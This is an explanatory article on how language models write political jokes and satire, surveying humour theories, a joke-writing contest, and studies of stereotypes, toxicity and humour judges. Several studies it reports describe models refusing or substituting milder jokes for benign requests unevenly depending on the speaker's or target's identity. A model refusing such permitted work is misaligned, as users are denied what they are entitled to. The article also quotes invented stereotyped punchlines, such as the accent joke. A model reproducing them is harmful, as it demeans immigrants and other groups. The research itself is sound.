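# Language models writing jokes and satire about current politics: offence, stereotypes and cultural context

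## What political humour do language models write, and what can go wrong?

People ask language models for political jokes, such as a one-liner on a budget vote, a roast of a party leader or a spoof headline about a summit. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write by predicting text. Its political jokes fail in opposite ways. Some insult people for who they are or repeat clichés about their group. At other times the model declines to write the joke, which researchers call a refusal, or writes one so mild that it criticises nobody.

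In an invented headline, "Transport minister flies to rail summit", the minister moved to the country as an adult and speaks with an accent. Here are two jokes about him.

> The minister did want to take the train, but the summit was this week.

> The minister spoke about delays for an hour. With that accent, everyone took it for a platform announcement.

The railway joke is satire, humour that criticises a person, institution or policy by ridicule. Its target (the person, group or institution a joke mocks) is a minister who runs the trains but avoids riding them. He could answer the criticism by publishing better punctuality figures. The accent joke is about the same minister, but its target includes everyone who talks like him. It depends on a stereotype, a fixed belief about what members of a group are like, in this case that foreigners cannot make themselves understood. Jokes that work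 by belittling their target, often for belonging to a group, are called disparagement humour. One sign that the accent joke belongs to this type is that it would work just as well on any foreign-born minister at any time.

Toxicity is how hateful, insulting or demeaning a text is, as scored by a human rater or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories). Offence is the reaction of a reader who finds a text insulting or improper, and it varies from reader to reader. The accent joke contains no slurs or swear words, so a classifier might well give it a low toxicity score even if it offends a listener with that accent. The railway joke could score close to zero and still annoy the minister's supporters.

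### How a model arrives at a joke

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the program works through a vast body of text and adjusts itself to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the ones before. The probability that it gives to a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

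In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers tune the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Raters who dislike insults push the model away from them, and may push it away from mockery in general. When a user types in the headline and asks for a joke, the model writes its response one word at a time, choosing each word according to its probabilities. Many current models write out some reasoning first. The basic procedure does not check who the minister is or whether people would find the joke funny.

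Language models favour probable words, which tend to make familiar jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite a 2023 experiment by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25 jokes. Stereotypes are also familiar, which is one reason a joke can be both funny and harmful.

Tikhonov and Ivanov built a system to avoid this problem for MWAHAHA, a 2026 joke-writing contest. Three models list and refine associations with the headline, then combine them into 50 candidate jokes. Software removes near-duplicates and jokes that break the contest's rules. A humour judge (a model, classifier or person that scores jokes for funniness) then picks the winner. Their judge compares jokes two at a time on 17 features, such as whether the punchline is clear, and weights the features by what human voters preferred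 in earlier comparisons.

After training on votes from the web forum Reddit, the judge predicted the preferred joke in 83% of other Reddit pairs. On two collections with different voters, it was right 52% and 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a language model which of two jokes was better did worse, matching the human choice in 32 to 41% of pairs. A system that selects the funniest of 50 jokes is therefore selecting for a particular audience, and its builders may not know which one.

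### Three theories of humour, and what they predict about offence

According to incongruity theory, people laugh when an expectation is broken. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026), which describes another entry in the contest, uses a version of the theory in which a joke overlays two partly compatible "scripts", or familiar patterns of events, and the punchline forces a switch between them. The railway joke opens with a busy minister choosing his transport and ends with trains that run days late. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of visual humour, lists the same mechanism for memes and cartoons, along with exaggeration, analogy and narrative structure.

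A study at the *Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum)* (2025) gives the theory some support. It took 1,182 pairs of words or phrases from imperfect puns and computed how far apart they were in meaning. The punning pairs were less alike than the same words and their synonyms, as the theory requires. This is an easy test to pass, though, because almost any two words are less alike than synonyms.

Incongruity theory predicts nothing directly about offence. The accent joke also has a switch that works, from a speech to a platform announcement, so a writer who aims only at surprise has no reason to prefer one joke to the other.

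According to superiority theory, people laugh because they feel better than someone else. Thomas Hobbes gave the theory its best-known form in the seventeenth century, when he described laughter as a feeling of "sudden glory". Readers who feel superior to a joke's target laugh, while those who share the mocked trait or side with the target feel insulted. On this view, the accent joke would offend immigrants and the railway joke would offend the minister's party. The theory explains political ridicule well but puns poorly, because a pun doesn't make anyone look inferior.

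The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed benign violation theory in 2010. According to the theory, people find something funny when they see it as a breach of a norm and, at the same time, as harmless. Readers take offence when they see the breach but don't find it harmless. Without a breach, a joke is neither offensive nor funny. This is the most useful of the three theories here because it covers both insulting jokes and blunted ones, and allows the same text to be funny to one reader and offensive to another.

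The theory is a weak guide for writing jokes in advance because only readers can decide what feels harmless. Šuppa and colleagues built it into their instructions, which require the model to write one line on what the joke violates and another on why that is safe before drafting the joke. The second line is a guess, since the model has no information about the readers. Bubus, Soyal and colleagues (2026), in *XplaiNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used the same theory and added a separate check for hate speech.

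### What current politics adds

A joke about a minister is about a real person, and both the minister and voters can read it. Satirical news also invents things about real people. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, note that such pieces are inaccurate without any intent to deceive, and that readers can still misinterpret them.

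Events in the news may also have victims. If the headline had reported a derailment, the same joke about late trains would have reached injured passengers and bereaved families, and the breach would not be harmless to them.

Jokes also presuppose cultural knowledge. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, give the example of a quip that new Teslas come with "an Elon Musk" instead of a new-car smell. The reader needs to know that musk is a scent, which a dictionary would explain, and also who runs Tesla. To test how well models handle such knowledge, they collected 600 jokes: 300 puns, 150 Reddit jokes that need knowledge of real people and events, and 150 Reddit jokes that do not. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, explained every joke, and a linguist scored the 4,800 explanations for accuracy and completeness.

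None of the eight models could reliably explain all the joke types. They left out necessary details more often than they made things up. Their difficulty was in connecting facts to oblique references. They are unlikely to have lacked the facts themselves, because the Reddit jokes dated from 2008 to 2019 and all the models had trained on material running up to at least 2023. When a joke is about this morning's news, a model may lack the facts as well.

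Newer and larger models have greatly narrowed this gap. Gupta and colleagues asked models to explain articles from two satirical outlets, *The Onion* in the United States and *The Betoota Advocate* in Australia, and to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind each. Four small models whose weights anyone can download averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 for naming the target. Roughly half of their answers got the lowest mark, often because the model restated the article's invented characters and events as fact. On a sample of 100 Australian articles, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.1 and 4.5, mostly without using the web search available to them.

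Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, awarded those marks. It gave lower marks than three human annotators did on the answers they checked, and it had no verified account of the events to mark against. The exact scores are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the gap between small and large models is too wide for marking alone to explain. Explaining satire is also a different task from writing it. Still, a model that cannot identify the target of a finished piece seems unlikely to target its own satire well, and small models are cheaper to run in bulk.

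### The MWAHAHA contest

Tikhonov and Ivanov entered MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), the largest organised test of joke writing from news headlines. It was the first task of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 309 people registered and 37 teams submitted systems. The main event was text only, in English, Spanish and Chinese, and in a side event, systems captioned short animated images.

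The organisers wanted new jokes, so they set constraints that make it hard to copy an old one. A system received a recent headline to joke about, a pair of words that rarely occur together, or both. Of the 300 test items in each language, Šuppa and colleagues count 275 with only a headline, 24 with both, and one with only a word pair. The joke had to refer to the headline without copying it, within 900 characters in English and Spanish or 300 in Chinese. The items that Šuppa and colleagues reproduce include a headline on the European Union's attempt to regulate AI, but also less political news, such as an airline cutting seats in Spain and a rise in Nvidia's sales.

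Human voters decided the ranking. The task site, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), describes "battles" in which a voter sees two texts that different systems wrote for the same prompt and chooses the funnier. Anybody on the internet could vote, and the results page for MWAHAHA adds that the organisers also paid annotators through Prolific, a recruitment service. From the votes they computed ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each system a strength $R$ such that differences in strength best account for who beat whom. On the scale familiar from chess,

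$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Systems whose ratings the votes could not reliably separate shared a rank.

For comparison, the organisers entered their own system, which used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025. The system tied for first place in every part of the contest.

| Language | Systems ranked | Highest rating | Gemini 2.5 Flash, simply prompted |
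|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 | 1081 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 1081 |
| Spanish | 16 | 1182 (RAGthoven) | 1140 |
| Chinese | 21 | 1120 (xxl_6699) | 1053 |

Nine systems shared first place in English and eight in Chinese. In the forum thread *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), a competing team asked whether the yardstick counted, and the organiser Santiago Castro replied that it did. Among these figures, the clearest lead over the yardstick by a system with a fully described method is in Spanish, where RAGthoven, built by Šuppa and colleagues, stood 42 points ahead. By the formula above, that means winning about 56 battles in 100, but there were too few votes to rule out a tie.

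RAGthoven was far more elaborate than its rival. One stage planned the joke using examples from a small joke collection, another wrote twelve versions, and two more criticised the versions and chose among them. Its builders also tried letting models run these stages freely, with up to 36 rounds of work per joke. They saw no improvement, though they judged this themselves on only 12 English items. Ordinary users can already get about the best joke the contest could show by making a plain request to a good general model, and they will also get whatever is wrong with such jokes.

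The contest provides little evidence about offence. Voters were asked only which text was funnier, and the organisers' account of the voting mentions no rating for offence or toxicity. Voters who found a joke insulting could vote for the other one or skip the pair, and skipped pairs did not count. A joke that pleased six voters in ten and disgusted the other four would still have won. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) has since reused the 300 English prompts to compare models.

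The printed examples are mild. Given the European Union headline, Gemini 3 Pro, working inside RAGthoven, joked that killer robots would have to accept all cookies before firing. The joke satirises an institution rather than an individual. RAGthoven's standing instructions help explain this, because they banned slurs and stereotypes and directed the model to avoid "targeting people or groups" and to prefer harmless objects. A model that followed them would not write the accent joke or the one about the minister and his train.

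## Why do models' jokes drift towards stereotypes and insults?

A model without instructions like RAGthoven's can produce the accent joke in two ways. It may write the joke directly, since a familiar stereotype makes a probable punchline. Or it may write several jokes, most of them harmless, and a humour judge may then pick the stereotyped one. The second way is easy to miss because nobody has to ask for a stereotype, and the judge only has to score stereotyped jokes a little higher than others of the same quality.

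### How picking the funniest joke can pick a stereotype

A pipeline that writes several jokes and keeps the best one follows a short rule. Write $\mathcal{J}$ for the set of candidate jokes and $H(j)$ for the judge's humour score of joke $j$. The output is

$$j^*=\underset{j\in\mathcal{J}}{\arg\max}\;H(j),$$

the joke with the highest score. Nothing else about the joke matters unless it changes $H$.

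Suppose a model writes five punchlines to finish the sentence "The transport minister flew to the rail summit because…", about the foreign-born minister from the earlier jokes. In this invented example, each punchline has a quality score out of ten, for how good the joke is, and a stereotype score from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The judge slightly favours stereotypes, so its humour score is the sum of the two.

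| Punchline | Quality | Stereotype score | Humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…he needed to arrive this year." | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| "…the replacement bus was full." | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| "…the ticket office couldn't understand a word he said." | 6.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| "…in his country, people ride on the roof." | 5.9 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| "…planes are quicker." | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The pipeline outputs the ticket-office joke, although the joke about arriving this year is better. The five candidates have an average stereotype score of 0.34, but the chosen joke scores 0.8. A bonus of 0.63 points instead of 1 would have changed which joke the pipeline chose.

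More candidates make the effect larger. Suppose that humour scores and stereotype scores both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they rise in lockstep). Picking the top joke out of $n$ then raises the expected stereotype score by

$$\rho\, e_n\, \sigma_s.$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the stereotype scores, and $e_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average. For five candidates $e_n$ is about 1.16, and for 50 it is about 2.25. A judge's preference for stereotypes would therefore raise the chosen joke's stereotype score about twice as much in a system with 50 candidates, like the one Tikhonov and Ivanov entered in MWAHAHA, as in a system with five.

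One of the 17 features in Tikhonov and Ivanov's joke judge is "Character-Driven Humor", which covers the use of "established stereotypes or behaviors" to anchor a joke. That wording also covers stock characters such as the absent-minded professor. They built the feature list by asking a language model how the two jokes in each pair differed, then grouping thousands of its answers. Their paper does not report the feature's weight, so the judge may reward it, penalise it or ignore it. Tikhonov and Ivanov recommend explicit safety filtering, but the filters they describe do not check for offence.

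If a judge favours stereotypes, that preference usually comes from the examples of humour in its training data and not from a separate term that developers could delete. *This joke is [MASK]* (2022) traced an older humour classifier's verdicts back to the training examples that influenced them most. The ten most influential examples had an average offence score of 1.39 when the test text was humorous and 0.45 when it was not, compared with 0.64 for the whole training set. Part of the gap may exist because the jokes in the collection are more offensive than the unfunny texts. Still, a classifier that learns what humour is from offensive jokes is likely to score them highly.

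### Ten thousand jokes without punchlines

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on this question in *Engagement Undermines Safety*. They started with about 540,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes and used a classifier to find the ones that contained stereotypes. They then cut off the punchlines, discarded every setup that the classifier still flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the rest. This gave the models neutral setups that left room for a stereotype in the punchline.

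Six open models, whose weights anyone can download, then each wrote five punchlines per setup, finishing the joke in under 50 words. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Mistral Small 24B and three sizes of OLMo 2, all with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example from the paper, the smallest OLMo model made a pun on "bar", meaning both a standard and a pub, that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irish.

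The researchers repeated the exercise with persona prompts, which tell a model to write as a given character or comedian. They used 50 famous comedians, including Lucille Ball, Richard Pryor and Jerry Seinfeld, and told the model to copy each comedian's style and words. Six models each wrote five punchlines per comedian for each of 10,000 setups, making 15 million jokes.

They scored the jokes for stereotypes and toxicity in two ways. Specialised classifiers gave one set of verdicts. A general language model gave another by choosing among three labels, such as "Not Toxic", "Mild Toxic" and "Severe Toxic". These are the averages over the six models:

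| Share of jokes | Scored by | No persona | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotyped | Language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic | Classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic | Language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The two methods' toxicity rates differ by a factor of two, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many jokes were insulting. Changes between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves when both methods show them. Personas raised toxicity in all six models on both measures, most of all in Mistral Small, where the rate went from 28.5% to 41.0% according to the language model that rated the jokes. The evidence that personas increased stereotypes is weaker. Stereotypes rose in every model according to the classifier, but according to the rating language model they rose in four and fell in two, with an average increase of less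 than one percentage point.

Some of the increase comes from faithful imitation. Don Rickles, who was on the list, was famous for insulting people, and a model that copies him well will insult people too. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the rates were already high when the prompt named no comedian.

Those rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose setups that lead to stereotypes. The finding that more than half of the punchlines contained one can't be used to estimate how often a model would stereotype someone when asked for a joke about a budget vote. It also doesn't show that models are worse than people. The original human jokes would have scored 100% on the same measure, but that comparison would be unfair to the people who wrote them, because the sample included only human jokes that the classifier had flagged.

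### Do the judges prefer stereotyped jokes?

To score funniness, Dogra and colleagues trained a model to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on r/Jokes. On jokes held back from training, its predictions correlated with the real votes at about 0.5, accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation. For each setup, the researchers kept the highest-scoring punchline, as a joke-writing pipeline would.

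The winning punchlines had an average humour score of 0.834 without a stereotype, 0.869 with a subtle one and 0.891 with a strong one, a total rise of 7%. The score rose almost as much with toxicity, from 0.844 to 0.900. The paper's abstract gives gains of 10% to 21%, which roughly match the largest rises in single models. In the most extreme case, Mistral Small's mildly toxic jokes scored 20% above its non-toxic ones, but its severely toxic jokes scored only 4% above them.

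The difference is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the score is a logarithm of upvotes. Converted back to votes, the gap between 0.834 and 0.891 is less than one predicted upvote, whichever common base the logarithm uses. A small preference can still decide the winner when candidates are close, as in the invented example. The scorer was also trained on the votes of one community, r/Jokes, and may not predict what readers of political satire find funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov's Reddit-trained judge did little better than chance at predicting other people's votes.

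Dogra and colleagues kept one winning punchline per setup, and the averages they report compare winners from different setups. This loses the advantage of having each model write several punchlines for the same neutral setup, which they argue makes their comparison work like a controlled experiment. A setup about a married couple might both attract votes and lead to a stereotyped punchline, which would produce the same pattern even if stereotypes had no effect on the scores. Comparing rival punchlines for the same setup would be a much better test, and the researchers have the data for it.

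They also had a language model label each joke "Not Funny", "Amusing" or "Hilarious". Averaged over the six joke-writing models, the labels fell out like this:

| Type of joke | Not Funny | Amusing | Hilarious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stereotyped | 11.9% | 19.3% | 68.7% |
| Subtly stereotyped | 7.8% | 24.3% | 67.9% |
| Strongly stereotyped | 11.5% | 7.5% | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 11.8% | 26.1% | 62.1% |
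| Mildly toxic | 4.3% | 5.2% | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 9.0% | 8.0% | 83.0% |

The judge labelled 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes "Hilarious", compared with 68.7% of unstereotyped ones. It labelled about the same share of both groups unfunny, so the difference came almost entirely from fewer strongly stereotyped jokes being in the middle category. Subtly stereotyped jokes were no more likely to be labelled "Hilarious" than unstereotyped ones. The judge's labels were also very generous overall, with more than two thirds of all the jokes labelled "Hilarious".

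The published shares allow a rough estimate of how the mix would change if a pipeline kept only the jokes to which this judge gave the top label. Toxic jokes would rise from about 35% of the total to 42%. Stereotyped jokes of both kinds together would barely change, going from 58% to 59%, while strongly stereotyped jokes would rise from about 16% to 18%.

Dogra and colleagues also found that the humour label correlates with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21). By the formula above, choosing the best of 50 jokes would raise the stereotype score by 0.22 standard deviations and the toxicity score by 0.47. These estimates are rough, because real labels do not follow a bell curve and the researchers calculated the correlations over all the jokes, not over different punchlines for one headline.

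Humour scores also varied with the kind of stereotype. Among the jokes written by the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, those with gender stereotypes had the highest average score (0.780). Those with racial stereotypes had the lowest (0.612), below even jokes that mentioned none of the groups (0.669). Jokes with religious stereotypes scored almost the same (0.747) as jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it (0.746), so their score may have come from the subject rather than the stereotype.

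Dogra and colleagues describe their results as a "bias amplification loop", in which models write what judges reward, but they measured only one round. A real loop would require developers to train a new model on the winning jokes, have it write more, and repeat. If each new model exactly reproduced the mix of jokes labelled "Hilarious" in the previous round, the share of strongly stereotyped jokes would rise from 16% to about 31% in five rounds. This figure is an extrapolation from the published labels, and the study did no retraining that could confirm it. The calculation shows why a small preference matters more in training, where its effect can build up over rounds, than in a single choice.

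### Uncertainty and surprisal

The experiment also examined the first route, in which the model itself favours the stereotype. Dogra and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that a model assigns while it writes. Call the setup $x$ and the punchline $y$, with $|y|$ words. The model's vocabulary is $V$, and $P_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<i})$ is the probability that it gives to word $w$ at position $i$, after everything before it. Uncertainty is

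$$U(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\sum_{w\in V}P_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<i})\,\log P_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

and surprisal is

$$S(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words, averaged over the punchline. Surprisal depends only on the words that actually appear in the punchline, and is high when the model gave them low probabilities. Suppose a model is about to describe a train and gives "late" a probability of 0.5, and "full" and "cancelled" 0.25 each. With natural logarithms, its uncertainty is 1.04 whichever word comes next. The surprisal is 0.69 if the word is "late" and 1.39 if it is "cancelled".

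Average uncertainty rose from 2.74 for unstereotyped punchlines to 2.91 for subtle stereotypes and 2.93 for strong ones, which means the models had more ways to continue when they wrote stereotyped jokes. Surprisal rose with stereotyping in the Llama and Mistral models, from 2.65 to 2.75, but fell in the OLMo models, from 2.83 to 2.76.

The researchers had expected stereotyped words to be less probable, because they assumed safety training would have made models avoid them. For the OLMo models, stereotyped words were on average slightly more probable, with a difference equivalent to a typical probability of 6.3% per word instead of 5.9%. Over a punchline of 20 words, that difference would make a stereotyped version about four times as probable as an unstereotyped one. If that is right, a stereotype is close to a default for these models, and they would drift towards it even without a judge.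 Readers might also find such a joke stale, since according to incongruity theory a joke has to break an expectation.

The OLMo result rests mainly on the largest model, in which surprisal fell steadily from 2.85 to 2.70. In the smallest it fell and then partly recovered, and in the middle one it was 2.65 without a stereotype and 2.66 with a strong one. Dogra and colleagues also concede that stereotypes may be predictable in all kinds of writing, and they didn't compare the jokes with other texts. The jokes had also been on Reddit for years, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make their stereotyped endings more probable.

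Toxic punchlines were less predictable to the model than harmless ones, with a surprisal of 3.19 for mild toxicity and 2.81 for severe toxicity, against 2.63 for none. Together with the humour labels, this suggests that stereotypes and insults arise at different stages. Stereotypes seem to enter mostly when the model writes, and they remained common even when the researchers asked for inoffensive punchlines. Insults are less predictable to the model, but they gain more than stereotypes do when a judge picks the winning punchline.

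### Satirical headlines

Reddit jokes are very different from political satire, so Dogra and colleagues also analysed headlines from an earlier experiment. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) took headlines from *The Onion* that players of an online game had edited to read like serious news, and asked language models to make them funny. In one edited headline, Barack Obama and Congress had to agree on a budget by 1 March. GPT-3.5 added "or face detention", and GPT-4 added "or risk being grounded". Both jokes portray politicians as naughty children without using a stereotype about a group.

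Ten American students rated the results, with three ratings for each headline. A majority found 54% of GPT-3.5's headlines at least slightly funny, 45% of GPT-4's and 34% of those from Mistral Instruct, a small open model, compared with 68% of *The Onion*'s own. The students often disagreed about whether a headline was funny. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

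Dogra and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, label the headlines for stereotypes and toxicity. They split the satire by the students' verdicts and published only percentages, so the counts in brackets are the whole numbers that fit those percentages.

| Share with a stereotype | Serious version | Model's satire | Satire rated funny | Satire rated not funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
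| GPT-3.5 | 8.5% (7 of 82) | 18.3% (15 of 82) | 20.5% (9 of 44) | 15.8% (6 of 38) |
| GPT-4 | 8.5% (8 of 94) | 13.8% (13 of 94) | 20.5% (8 of 39) | 9.1% (5 of 55) |
| Mistral Instruct | 9.1% (9 of 99) | 18.2% (18 of 99) | 23.5% (8 of 34) | 15.4% (10 of 65) |

All three models added stereotypes when they turned serious headlines into satire, and in all three the stereotypes were more common in the headlines that people found funny. Because the judges were human, this second pattern is the study's best evidence that choosing the funniest satire could also select for stereotypes, and that automatic scorers are not the only cause.

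Still, the evidence is thin. The difference for GPT-3.5 would have vanished if two of its nine funny stereotyped headlines had been labelled differently for stereotypes. Across all three models, stereotypes appear in 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 unfunny ones, a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for a rise from serious to satirical versions is somewhat stronger. No single model's rise is significant at that level when the two sets are treated as separate samples, but a test that paired each headline with its rewrite might show a clearer effect. The published totals are not enough to run that test.

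The toxicity labels are less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 82% of the serious headlines toxic, more than twice the rate that the language model judge found among the Reddit jokes. Serious headlines are unlikely to be more toxic than jokes built on stereotype-prone setups, so the labels probably reflect something else, perhaps unpleasant subjects in the news. The rise to 89% for GPT-3.5's satire and the fall to 78% for Mistral's are therefore very weak evidence about insults. The stereotype labels are also in some doubt, because the same model produced them and the researchers report no human check of either set of labels.

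The starting point is also flawed, because the serious versions that Dogra and colleagues call real news headlines are edited satire. *The Onion*'s writers chose the subjects for their comic potential, so the serious versions may already contain more sensitive material than a newspaper's front page.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

These systems are all far behind the leading models of 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the six open models were small even when they were new. Nobody appears to have repeated the punchline experiment on current models, but some evidence about newer models as judges suggests a different conclusion.

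In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five models play Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately tasteless party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played 4,947 rounds with the same ten cards a human player had seen online, then replayed every round with the cards in a new order. The researchers told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were acceptable.

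Cards about identity, such as race, gender, disability or nationality, made up 10% of the human choices but only 3% to 5% of the models'. The models also chose these cards less often than they would have by picking at random. This suggests that newer judges don't share the preference for such material that Dogra and colleagues found in theirs. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason. Four of the five models favoured jokes about bodily functions and sex more than the human players did, so they were not avoiding crude material in general. The exception, GPT-5.2, chose fewer sexual cards than the humans.

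This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies measured different things. Fettach and colleagues used an older language model to label only the topic of each card. A card can mention a nationality without stereotyping it, and an apparently harmless card can complete a sentence in a bigoted way. The human players had also chosen to play a game known for offensive jokes, so their 10% is not a neutral standard. Still, the study shows that it is risky to assume every language model judge rewards stereotypes.

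It also raises doubts about using a model to judge humour at all. The five models picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds. Guessing would have matched the player in 10% of rounds, and choosing the card most popular with other players would have matched in 19%. When the researchers shuffled the cards, a model repeated its choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds. Any two models agreed in 21% to 45% of rounds, well above their agreement with people.

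*HumorRank* similarly reports that no language model it tested judged humour reliably by default, and that some favoured jokes from their own model family. Its main judge, which was given detailed instructions, is Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that labelled the satirical headlines. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked nine joke-writing models almost identically, agreeing on the order of 34 of 36 pairs. Given what Fettach and colleagues found, this agreement may reflect preferences that models share with each other more than with readers.

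In the card game, cards about politics and society made up 14% of the human choices and 6% to 8% of the models', a difference that may matter more for political jokes than the earlier figure. A pipeline that relied on one of these newer judges might drop the accent joke, but it could easily drop the railway joke too and keep one about the minister's digestion.

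## Are all groups and politicians joked about alike?

Whether a model writes the accent joke may also depend on who asks for it and whose accent it mocks. Suppose one user requests a joke by a native-born commuter about an immigrant minister, and another requests a joke by an immigrant commuter about a native-born minister. If the model consistently writes one and refuses the other across many wordings, the swapped identities must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. It applies counterfactual fairness, an idea Matt Kusner and colleagues named in 2017. By this standard, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

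### Swapping the speaker and the target

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, ran this test on five models. They wrote 80 request templates. Half were benign, such as asking for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle, and half were malicious, such as asking for a joke attacking people for being lazy. They filled the templates with 121 speaker–target pairs drawn from 33 identities, and also wrote versions that named only a target. Each model received 12,320 requests.

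GPT-4o then checked whether each response contained the joke the user asked for. Anything else counted as a refusal, including a milder joke offered instead. A human annotator agreed with 97% of a sample of 1,540 verdicts.

Write $RR(A\to B)$ for the share of requests that a model refuses when a speaker from group $A$ jokes about group $B$. The measure of unequal treatment is

$$|RR(A\to B)-RR(B\to A)|.$$

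The table shows this gap in percentage points for seven of the ten identity categories. For each category, it uses the pair that the researchers identified as having the widest gap.

| Joke that models refused more often than its reverse | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy speaker, poor target | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
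| Able-bodied speaker, physically disabled target | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White speaker, Black target | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight speaker, gay target | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| American speaker, Yemeni target | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Male speaker, female target | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist speaker, Jewish target | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

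Grok 4, which the researchers included because its developer trained it with fewer restrictions, had significant gaps only for race and disability. The other four models followed similar social rankings, even where the order is debatable. On average, they refused 71% of jokes by Americans about Chinese people and 41% of jokes by Chinese people about Americans. They refused 47% of jokes by lawyers about janitors and 20% of jokes by janitors about lawyers.

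GPT-4o also refused in different ways depending on the race of the speaker and the target. When it turned down a White speaker's joke about a Black target, it refused outright in 62.7% of cases, compared with 25.0% when it turned down a Black speaker's joke about a White target. In the latter case, it more often supplied a different joke.

These averages combine benign and malicious requests, but the malicious ones alone can't account for the widest gap. That gap is 67.5 points, or 54 of 80 requests, and only 40 of the 80 were malicious. Claude 3.5 Haiku must therefore have refused at least 14 more of the 40 benign requests when a wealthy person was joking about a poor one than when the roles were reversed.

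Kim and colleagues sum up their result as a finding about speakers, with models refusing jokes from privileged people more often. Their own figures suggest that the target matters more. They define a speaker effect as the change in the refusal rate when the request names a speaker,

$$SE(A\to B)=RR(A\to B)-RR(B),$$

where $RR(B)$ is the refusal rate for jokes about $B$ with no speaker named. The gap between the two directions then splits into a part due to targets and a part due to speakers:

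$$RR(A\to B)-RR(B\to A)=\big[RR(B)-RR(A)\big]+\big[SE(A\to B)-SE(B\to A)\big].$$

When no speaker was named, GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people 52.5 points more often than jokes about skinny people. Naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, while naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25 points. This narrowed the gap to 43.75 points, so the gap came from the target of the joke rather than the speaker. For wealth, where the gaps were widest, naming the speaker made no significant difference in either direction in any model.

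The speaker's identity mattered much more when the joke was about their own group. Saying that a fat person was telling the joke about fat people cut refusals by 31 to 45 points in every model except Grok 4. A model might therefore write the accent joke for someone who claims to share the accent. It can't check the claim, and readers who later see the joke online may not know who asked for it.

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the size of the gaps may have changed a good deal since.

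### The same joke from different people

Kim and colleagues also tested how models interpret finished jokes. They took 400 jokes that mention no identity and asked each model whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain, changing only who was speaking to whom. When an able-bodied person told the jokes to a disabled listener, the models chose "malicious" 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% the other way round.

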